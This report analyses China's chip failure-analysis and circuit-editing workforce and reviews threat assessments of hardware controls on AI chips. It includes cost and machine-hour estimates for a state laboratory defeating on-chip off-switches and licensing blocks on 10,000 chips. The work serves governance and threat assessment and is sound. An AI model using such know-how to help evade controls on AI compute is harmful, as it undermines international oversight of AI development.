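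Neither SMIC nor Huawei appears to publish a list of the microscopes it owns, and as commercial buyers they rarely need to issue public tenders. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei is testing faster versions of its processor cores in its own laboratories, which is evidence of electrical testing but not of any particular microscope. Both companies have used Giga Force, so outside laboratories may have done some of their failure analysis.

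Some of SMIC's know-how also came from abroad. Liang Mong Song, who became its co-chief executive in 2017, had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and foreign toolmakers train their customers' engineers. This foreign help makes SMIC's progress weaker evidence of what China could have done alone, but it hardly changes what SMIC's engineers can do now.

That knowledge is also spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another large Chinese chipmaker. Hua Hong will have to repeat part of the yield learning because its machines and production lines differ from SMIC's. If it succeeds, engineers at more than one Chinese company will have experience with faults at these dimensions. The order to SMIC suggests that the government could also direct a chipmaker to share its failure-analysis expertise with a state laboratory.

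SMIC's production is therefore fairly strong evidence that Chinese engineers have access to good failure-analysis tools and can use them, but almost no evidence that Chinese microscope makers could build replacements.

### Working without the design files

SMIC's engineers have the design files for a Kirin chip, but a laboratory studying a Blackwell chip would probably have none. The teardown firms also work without design files, so their results are a useful guide to how much an outsider can learn.

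Analysts who examine a finished chip can learn a great deal about how the factory made it. Ahmad and Wagner labelled the main blocks of the Kirin 9030 and measured its fins, gates and wires layer by layer, in a laboratory that SemiAnalysis had spent only about a year and a half building. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and reconstructs the production process and the complete set of lithography masks.

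Finding a particular circuit is harder. When Ahmad and Wagner were looking for logic circuits in the graphics processor, one cut exposed an odd pattern of fins, and X-ray analysis showed that they had cut into an adjacent block of memory. They also couldn't identify any design changes in the smallest processor cores from the picture of the chip alone. A licensing circuit could be much smaller than a processor core and have no distinctive pattern, so a laboratory might have to trace its wires through many layers to identify it.

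Geekerwan's teardown suggests that an outsider in China can buy some of this work. The Chinese channel used a laboratory that cut up a stacked chip and reconstructed its internal structure in 3D, apparently without Huawei's design files. Bùi doesn't name the laboratory, so it may have been abroad. It would also take much more work to get from a 3D model of the structure to a diagram of how the circuits work.

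Getting a chip to cut is less of a problem. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list" in October 2025. The firm still published its findings on the Kirin 9030 that December.

### Finding a fault and altering a chip

Even an excellent yield at SMIC is poor evidence of the skill needed to tamper with a chip and keep it working, because SMIC can raise its yield without repairing any chips.

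The narrowest wires in the Kirin 9030 are hard to reach. Ahmad and Wagner describe 14 layers of metal, with these wires at the bottom. To cut one from above, an operator would have to get an ion beam through 13 layers without breaking anything the chip needs. To cut it from the back of the chip, the operator would have to thin the silicon and pass between the transistors.

Huawei is more likely than SMIC to have practised circuit edit on working chips, because Huawei designs the chips. It has released a new phone processor almost every year since 2023, but there seems to be no public account of it editing one at 7 nanometres.

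Failed dies from China's chip production could at least be used to practice circuit editing. If the 30% yield estimate for the 910B was right, SMIC scrapped more than two dies for every good one. Many failed dies still partly work, so an operator could edit one and then test whether the change worked. The wires on N+3 dies would be nearly as closely spaced as those in a Blackwell, and ruining a die would cost almost nothing.

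## Workforce counts: how many people can use these tools well

There appears to be no reliable national count of China's chip failure analysts, the engineers who find faults in chips. Figures exist for conference attendance, training courses and the staff of a few companies, but most of them cover scientists who study materials or proteins. An estimate based on what commercial laboratories earn puts the number of chip failure analysts at between 3,500 and 14,000. Perhaps fewer than 200 people can rewire a finished chip, and it is unclear whether any of them has done so on a chip as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell.

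### Materials scientists, failure analysts and circuit editors

A materials scientist with a TEM usually has plenty of sample. If a slice of steel or battery electrode comes out too thick, the scientist can cut another from nearby. The hard part is aligning the microscope well and understanding the image.

A failure analyst has to find one defect among billions of transistors. That means reading electrical test results and layout drawings, and deciding which test to do first, because cutting into a chip destroys evidence. A good university microscopist could learn this, but only by working on many failed chips.

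A circuit editor uses the same ion beam on a chip that has to work afterwards. The editor watches for small changes in the signal as the beam passes from one layer to the next, and has to stop the beam before it damages anything else. Few people get much practice, because chip designers need circuit edits only occasionally.

### Conference attendance

The Chinese Electron Microscopy Society held its 2026 national conference in Nanjing from October 16 to 20. Tescan, an exhibitor, forecast attendance of about 2,000 in its *2026 National Conference on Electron Microscopy*. 吴 covered CIQTEK's TEM launch at the conference but didn't report actual attendance.

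| Meeting | Date | Attendance | Source of the figure | Mainly attended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National electron microscopy conference, Nanjing | October 2026 | About 2,000 | Exhibitor's forecast | Materials scientists |
| National cryo-electron microscopy symposium, Harbin | July 2025 | More than 400 | News report | Biologists |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences microscopy meeting | December 2022 | More than 300, plus 2,560 online viewers | News report | Life scientists |

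The Harbin figure comes from China Daily's *Ninth National Symposium on Cryo-EM and Structural Biology held in Harbin* (2025). The Academy's figure comes from China Daily's *Conference on electron microscopy held* (2023). Adding the three figures would count some people twice.

Even the national electron microscopy conference has little to do with chips. Gatan's *2025 China Electron Microscopy Society National EM Meeting* reports that the previous year's conference in Wuhan had fifteen sub-forums in materials science and life sciences. In Nanjing, the ion-beam session covered uses in materials science. The society had a similar emphasis by 2012, when *Prof. Zhiwei Shan was elected the standing director of the 9th CEMS* (Penghan, 2012) reported that it had chosen the head of a nanomaterials centre at Xi'an Jiaotong University to lead its ion-beam committee.

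Attendance is also a poor guide to how many people operate electron microscopes. By the lowest estimates from trade data, China has about 1,000 TEMs and 3,500 SEMs. If each has even one regular operator, most operators were not in Nanjing. Some attendees were also there to sell microscopes.

No current membership total for the Chinese electron microscopy society (中国电子显微镜学会) seems to be public, but a list of names would be more useful. *2010年全国电子显微学会议暨第八届海峡两岸电子显微学学术研讨会日程安排* (2010), the programme for the society's conference that year, came with a list of participants. With similar lists for later years, a researcher could count the participants from chip companies and see whether the number was rising.

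### Papers

Publication counts also overrepresent materials scientists. China publishes more materials science papers than any other country, and many of them contain electron microscope images, but a researcher who images battery powders may never have opened a chip.

Papers on chip failure analysis would be more relevant evidence. Many of them appear at two conferences, ISTFA in the United States and IPFA in Asia, so a researcher could sort the papers by the authors' employers and compare China with Taiwan, Japan and the United States. No one appears to have published such a count. A low Chinese share would be only weak evidence of a lack of skill, because chip factories have little reason to publish the causes of their failures.

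### Courses and certificates

University courses teach the physics of the microscope thoroughly. A 2025 course at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics scheduled 19 lectures between March 31 and June 12. Three were on crystal structure and diffraction, three on scanning TEM, three on spectroscopy, and only one on sample preparation, which takes up much of a failure analyst's day. Students presumably learn more about sample preparation at the microscope, but the course is clearly for people who will study materials.

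Practical training is harder to provide because only a few people can use a microscope at once. 西湖大学's *原位冷冻电镜培训班(In situ Cryo-ET Workshop 2025)报名通知* (2025) invited people to a three-day workshop on cryo-electron microscopy at Westlake University in Hangzhou, but limited the practical part to 16 people. The summer school named after K. H. Kuo, a pioneer of electron microscopy in China, also teaches cryo-electron microscopy. According to the organisers' notice for August 2026, it has introduced young researchers to the field since 2008. These courses produce more skilled microscopists, but not many who know chips.

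The Japanese Society of Microscopy (日本顕微鏡学会) holds a national test of practical skill every autumn in Tokyo, Kyoto and Fukuoka, and certifies those who pass as electron microscope technicians, in two grades. Its brochure doesn't give the number who pass. That number would include biologists as well as engineers, so it couldn't be compared with an estimate of Chinese failure analysts.

The closest Chinese event of this kind dealt with standards. *第十一届全国微束分析国家标准宣贯会暨CSTM科学试验团体标准编制培训会* (2025), a notice from 全国微束分析标准化技术委员会, the national committee for microbeam analysis standards, announced a two-day meeting in Ningbo in April 2025. The meeting was meant to help companies and institutes apply technical standards when they seek quality certification or laboratory accreditation. Engineers could learn there how to document a measurement properly, but they would still have to learn on the job how to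 find a broken wire.

### Training by foreign suppliers and employers

The companies that sell the instruments do much of the practical teaching. A supplier's engineers normally train the first operators when they install a microscope, and its application specialists help later with difficult samples. According to 吴, Chinese TEM users have depended heavily on outside companies for software and application support, among other things. Under an export ban, laboratories would lose some of this advice as well as spare parts.

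Suppliers also teach people who aren't yet their customers. The Beijing unit of Bruker, which makes X-ray analysers, helped organise the Ningbo meeting. 仪器信息网's *直播预告!iCEM 2022之先进电子显微学技术及应用专场篇* advertised a four-day online conference in July 2022, run jointly with the Chinese society, that included a session on operating technique. Application engineers from Tescan's Chinese business and from CIQTEK spoke in another session. CIQTEK can therefore take over some of this teaching, at least for the kinds of instrument it makes. It has no nanoprober, so has much less reason to employ people who can teach nanoprobing.

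Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. This makes it harder for American suppliers to send their most experienced people to factories like SMIC's, but the Chinese engineers they trained before then still have those skills.

Taiwan is the other obvious source of skill. Mainland engineers can learn Taiwanese methods at MA-tek and Sushi iST without mainland employers poaching anyone. The best-known individual recruit is Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, but his expertise is in chip production rather than failure analysis. There is no public count of failure analysts who have moved to mainland employers from Taiwan, or from companies like Thermo Fisher and Hitachi.

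Wintech has a similar route through its Singapore laboratory. In August 2026 it removed a planned Singapore analysis and research centre from its share sale, because waiting for approval to invest abroad could have delayed the sale. Wintech said in its notice of the change that it would still build the centre with other money. A later filing mentions a subsidiary in Malaysia. It is unclear whether Wintech rotates staff between countries, but if it does, its Suzhou engineers could keep learning on machines that suppliers would no longer sell to China.

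### Staff at the analysis firms

Company staff numbers are the best starting point for counting failure analysts. Wintech's April 2026 share incentive plan offered shares to ten people, or 1.06% of its workforce, which implies about 943 employees. According to the company's November 2026 prospectus, revenue in 2025 was 529.5 million yuan, which works out to about 560,000 yuan per employee.

Giga Force, with revenue of 669 million yuan and just over 1,200 employees, also earns about 560,000 yuan per employee, although part of its business is not laboratory analysis. This is almost the same as the previous result, so it is reasonable to apply the figure to other laboratories.

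Not all of these employees find faults in chips. Wintech's 2025 accounts list its main services as failure, materials and reliability analysis, and the company also needs salespeople, accountants and technicians. In 2023, failure and materials analysis brought in about 83% of its revenue. If its staff are split in the same proportion as revenue, about 780 people work in or support those two services. The same method gives about 760 for Giga Force's laboratory business. Even if only a third of these 1,540 people are analysts, the two companies employ about 500 analysts.

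Wintech's analysts get plenty of practice. Based on prices in its prospectus, the company charged an average of about 12,400 yuan per job in 2025, which implies roughly 43,000 jobs, up from 28,000 in 2023. If between a third and two-thirds of its staff are analysts, each handled about 70 to 135 jobs a year. At that price, though, many jobs must be a single slice or a few images rather than a full investigation.

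Falling prices suggest that ordinary analysts are not very scarce. Wintech's average price fell by 13% between 2023 and the first half of 2026, to 12,100 yuan. The company blames competition and cost-cutting by customers, and notes that MA-tek, Sushi iST and Giga Force have all opened new laboratories. These competitors could hardly have staffed those laboratories and cut prices if ordinary analysts were very hard to find. However, the average could also have fallen because customers ordered simpler work, and the best analysts may still be scarce.

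Pay would be a more direct test, but no national pay figures for failure analysts seem to be available. Wintech's revenue per employee gives only a loose upper limit on its average pay, because revenue also has to cover its microscopes. Its incentive plan sets aside 3.32 million shares for the first ten recipients, about 332,000 each, at 13.35 yuan a share. The plan is open to directors, executives, core technical or business staff and foreign employees, so it could be meant to reward managers as much as to keep engineers who are hard to replace.

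Job advertisements would help too, because they often name the instrument and sometimes the process node. But counting them could overstate hiring, because one vacancy may appear on several websites and a company may advertise for months without hiring anyone.

### Bounds on the number of failure analysts

The broker's study of Wintech put Chinese spending on outside failure analysis at 2.74 billion yuan in 2023. The consultancy JW Insights (集微咨询) expected the wider market for outside chip analysis to grow by about 20% in 2025. If that spending grew at the same rate in both 2024 and 2025, it reached about 3.95 billion yuan, enough to support about 7,000 employees at 560,000 yuan of spending each.

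| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Employees supported by outside failure analysis | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Share who analyse chips | One-third | Two-thirds |
| Analysts in outside laboratories | about 2,300 | about 4,700 |
| Analysts in factories, design companies and state institutes | about 1,200 (half as many) | about 9,400 (twice as many) |
| Total | about 3,500 | about 14,000 |

The last two assumptions matter most, and both are guesses. SMIC, the memory chipmakers, Huawei and the military institutes don't publish the size of their failure-analysis teams. The estimate also leaves out people who do only materials analysis, some of whom could prepare a good TEM slice of a chip, and includes analysts who spend their careers on solder joints and 90-nanometre power chips.

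There seems to be no comparable headcount for the United States, Japan or Taiwan, but spending allows a rough comparison with the world as a whole. Wintech's October 2026 paper on its share sale cites JW Insights' estimates that outsourced chip analysis was worth 10.42 billion yuan in China in 2024 and $4.51 billion worldwide, which puts China's share at about 32%. China's share of the workers may be higher, because Chinese wages are lower than American ones, or lower, if foreign chipmakers do more of their analysis in-house, but either way China has many people who do this work professionally.

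Each chip may also need fewer people to analyze it. Wintech plans to hire specialists for its proposed AI system. The system would probably help beginners most, but it would help less with an unfamiliar foreign chip because Wintech's records come from its own customers' chips.

### How few people can edit circuits

Even less evidence exists about circuit editors, because nobody publishes the number of circuit-edit machines in China. The likely owners are the larger analysis firms, a few big chip designers and some state institutes. If 20 to 60 organisations have such a machine and each employs three trained operators, China has 60 to 180 circuit editors. Most probably work on older chips, because most chip designs don't use the newest processes.

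For 5-nanometre chips, the lower bound is zero, because neither Wintech nor Huawei appears to have published an example of a successful edit. Some of their engineers may well have done one, but customers pay for confidentiality, so there would be no public record of it.

A state laboratory would need only a handful of these people. It could recruit them from Wintech, Giga Force or Huawei, or train experienced failure analysts on SMIC's scrapped dies. Recruiting would be quicker, but colleagues might notice three or four specialists leaving a group this small. Training would depend on having at least one person who already knew how to teach the work.

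## What published threat assessments say about state laboratories

Researchers who write about governed AI chips mostly assume that a hostile state already has a good failure-analysis laboratory. They ask how many chips it could alter and whether anyone would notice, and they seldom count microscopes or circuit editors.

### Adversaries, covert and open

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) sorted attackers by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. As O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, a minimal adversary spends little and is anxious not to be caught, a covert one spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden, and an open one spends heavily and doesn't care who knows. CNAS added that companies don't usually design on-chip security to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

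Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks attackers by type, with companies lowest, then well-funded non-state groups, then states with specialised failure-analysis laboratories. Ansari thinks such a state could realistically edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or reverse-engineer the whole chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible to alter thousands of chips one by one, but gives no calculation to support this.

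A state that is cheating on a treaty it signed has to hide its work. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) imagine hundreds of specialists working on such a secret project, and thousands if the state breaks the treaty openly. A state that smuggled in its chips and never promised anything has even less reason to hide its work.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets the most specific goal, which is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. It proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which stops some essential function unless it has a valid licence. The main adversary is a secret billion-dollar project that isn't run by a state, and Petrie treats a state that openly unlocks its own chips as the "ambitious" case. Petrie therefore makes no firm promise that the design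 would withstand a Chinese state laboratory, and doesn't try to stop anyone from unlocking a hundred chips.

A threshold of 10,000 chips is sensible if satellites can detect anything larger. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that the smallest data centre satellites reliably detect is about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation before Blackwell. Smaller numbers can still matter. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips.

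### How little evidence there is on tamper-proofing

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reported limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates 18 months to four years for protection against states. Ansari gives the same range for on-chip controls and credits it to the CNAS report's authors, so the 2026 estimate may repeat one from January 2024. *AI Security Priorities* also notes that the main American standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with states in mind.

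Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standards, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Based on judgement rather than testing, Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably get through the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate what each one would cost to defeat. An enclosure for an AI chip is harder to build because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

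*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, calls the security problems of on-chip controls severe and unsolved. One expert interviewed for the paper said researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. The paper also cites a graduate student with a laptop who defeated a certified Intel security component in 2020. The student didn't need a microscope, so this example is poor evidence about state laboratories, but it suggests a state might not need one either.

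New designs often don't address invasive physical attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes built-in monitors to detect attempts to corrupt an AI model, excludes invasive attacks on the grounds that they defeat all hardware that isn't tamper-resistant.

### From preventing tampering to detecting it

The standard for tamper resistance has fallen since the early proposals. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that even highly sophisticated tampering could not bypass the control without permanently disabling the device. Ansari asks only that tampering cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and that tampering by a state leave evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what countries do with their nuclear material.

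Random checks could work quite well under a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 1.12 million advanced AI chips in Chinese hands. If China altered 10,000 of them (0.9%), inspectors who examined 330 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The check would work only if inspectors could recognise the alteration and China left the altered chips in the pool they sampled from. Baker and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart layer by layer and scanning them with an SEM, so inspectors would need their own failure-analysis laboratory.

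Evidence of tampering is useless if nobody inspects the chips, as with smuggled ones. It also comes too late if the control is meant to prevent some future use. To prevent that use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when somebody breaks in. Koopmanschap and Barten rely less on the chip itself and would put every AI chip in a monitored building where an operator can cut the power.

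Petrie and Aarne argue that a control can be worth having even if a state could defeat it, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect verification. The convention is a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

### One-time and per-chip effort

Anyone defeating a control does some of the work once and some of it on every chip:

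total effort = F + N × c

F is the one-time work of understanding the control and finding a way past it, N is the number of chips, and c is the work on each chip.

If every chip depends on the same secret, a laboratory that learns it from one chip can unlock the others with almost no extra work, so c is close to zero. A design flaw exploitable through software has the same effect. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

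If an attacker has to alter each chip physically, the cost per chip, c, stays high however much the laboratory has learned. Designers therefore try to make such alteration necessary. Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, only a public key that can check a licence but can't create one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design so that a successful attack works on only some of the chips. They also point out that a new generation of chips arrives about every two years, which may force an attacker to pay the fixed cost, F, again.

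When the attacker is a state, Ansari worries more about sabotage during design or production, because every chip in the production run would have the same weakness. China would find this difficult with a Blackwell, because both the designer and the factory are foreign. It would be easier with a control that the two countries developed together under a treaty, a risk that Petrie and Aarne discuss.

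The number of chips doesn't matter if the aim is to steal an AI model, since one compromised device may be enough.

### Machine-hours for 10,000 chips

None of these authors gives a time for altering one chip, so every input in this calculation is an assumption, and the values are probably generous to the attacker:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Working chips wanted | 10,000 |
| Preparing and testing each chip | 8 machine-hours |
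| Each change to a chip's circuits | 2 machine-hours |
| Chance that a change succeeds | 95% |
| Effect of one failed change | The chip is lost, and the laboratory learns this only at the end |
| Running time of each machine | 6,000 hours a year |

If each chip needs k changes, then, leaving out the one-time effort:

machine-hours = (10,000 ÷ 0.95^k) × (8 + 2k)

Petrie uses 10,000 security blocks per chip as an example and says an attacker would have to disable most of them. The last row of the results uses 5,000 blocks and assumes every change succeeds, because with a 95% success rate per change, practically no chip would survive.

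| Changes per chip | Chips attempted | Machine-hours | Machines needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | about 105,000 | 18 |
| 10 | about 16,700 | about 468,000 | 78 |
| 5,000, none failing | 10,000 | about 100 million | about 16,700 |

At $30,000 per chip and a guessed $1 million per machine, making ten changes to each chip would cost about $580 million before wages, which Petrie's billion-dollar project could afford. At 5,000 changes per chip, the machines alone would cost about $17 billion, and for half the chips to survive, no more than about one change in 7,200 could fail.

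The laboratory may run out of operators before it runs out of money. If every machine needs an operator all the time and each operator works 1,800 hours a year, making one change to each chip would take 58 operators, and making ten would take 260. China may have only 60 to 180 circuit editors. Spreading the ten-change job over three years would cut the number needed to 87, but O'Gara and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for about three years, so many of the chips would be nearly obsolete by the time the laboratory finished.

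The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a single change took 40 hours in total and succeeded only half the time, 10,000 chips would need 800,000 machine-hours, more than in the ten-change case. On the original assumptions, a laboratory making one change to each of only 2,048 chips, DeepSeek's number, could finish in a year with four machines.

### The case that a state could manage it

A state can wait, lose chips and spend years training people, all of which a company would find hard to justify. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state acting openly could make a successful alteration routine and repeat it on many chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper.

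A state could avoid the expensive route by putting its best people on finding a flaw that opens every chip, and given the record that Baker and colleagues describe, they might well succeed. It could also settle for a few thousand chips.

The strongest protections also haven't been built yet. According to Ansari, nobody has fabricated Petrie's off-switch or tested it against physical attack. Petrie allows each security block about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts this leaves enough room for defences against the less invasive attacks. Ansari also quotes an earlier RAND report's finding that the security features already in the H100 don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

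### The case that small features and scale would defeat it

Petrie first argues that the features on chips below about 7 nanometres are too small for the most common ion-beam machines, which use gallium, to resolve. This is a good argument against those machines, but a weaker one against a state, which could seek out a less common machine, such as one that uses neon. However, even the narrowest trenches a neon beam can cut are about as wide as the narrowest wires in a Blackwell chip, which leaves almost no room for error. Petrie also proposes putting the security transistors right beside the ones that do the chip's essential work, so that a slight miss would ruin the chip.

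The argument from scale is stronger because it doesn't depend on the quality of the tools. In the 5,000-change case, a laboratory with perfect machines and operators would still need thousands of each. If a manufacturer built the off-switch as Petrie describes it, with no flaw shared across chips, no state could feasibly alter 10,000 chips one at a time.

That argument doesn't apply to a simpler control with one weak point, so Ansari's claim that physical attacks don't scale is too general. It holds when an attacker must make thousands of changes to each chip, but if one change is enough, the obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, which a determined state could eventually overcome.

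### Facts and assumptions about China

These authors use few facts about China, and none about its failure-analysis laboratories.

| Source | Facts used about China | Assumption about states |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Export controls, and conflicting views of how far Chinese chipmaking lags | The most capable states have failure-analysis laboratories and can edit circuits |
| Petrie | None | A state may already have much of the expertise and equipment |
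| Petrie and Aarne | Chinese firms use weakened chips, and probably rented and smuggled ones; Chinese chipmakers are trying to catch up with TSMC | States can probably defeat the best current enclosures |
| Baker and colleagues | China as a possible treaty partner that wouldn't trust American suppliers, or be trusted by them | A government could get its chip designers, factories and cloud companies to deceive inspectors together |
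| Koopmanschap and Barten | An estimate of 1.12 million advanced AI chips | Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips |

China has a stock of imported TEMs, so it is safe to assume that it has the tools for imaging. It is much less certain that it has the tools for circuit edit.

The authors may also underestimate how much a Chinese laboratory would know before it started. Baker and colleagues mention reports that thieves have already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. If China had the design drawings for a governed chip, its engineers could find the control much faster, but they would still have to alter the chips one at a time unless the drawings revealed a flaw they all shared.
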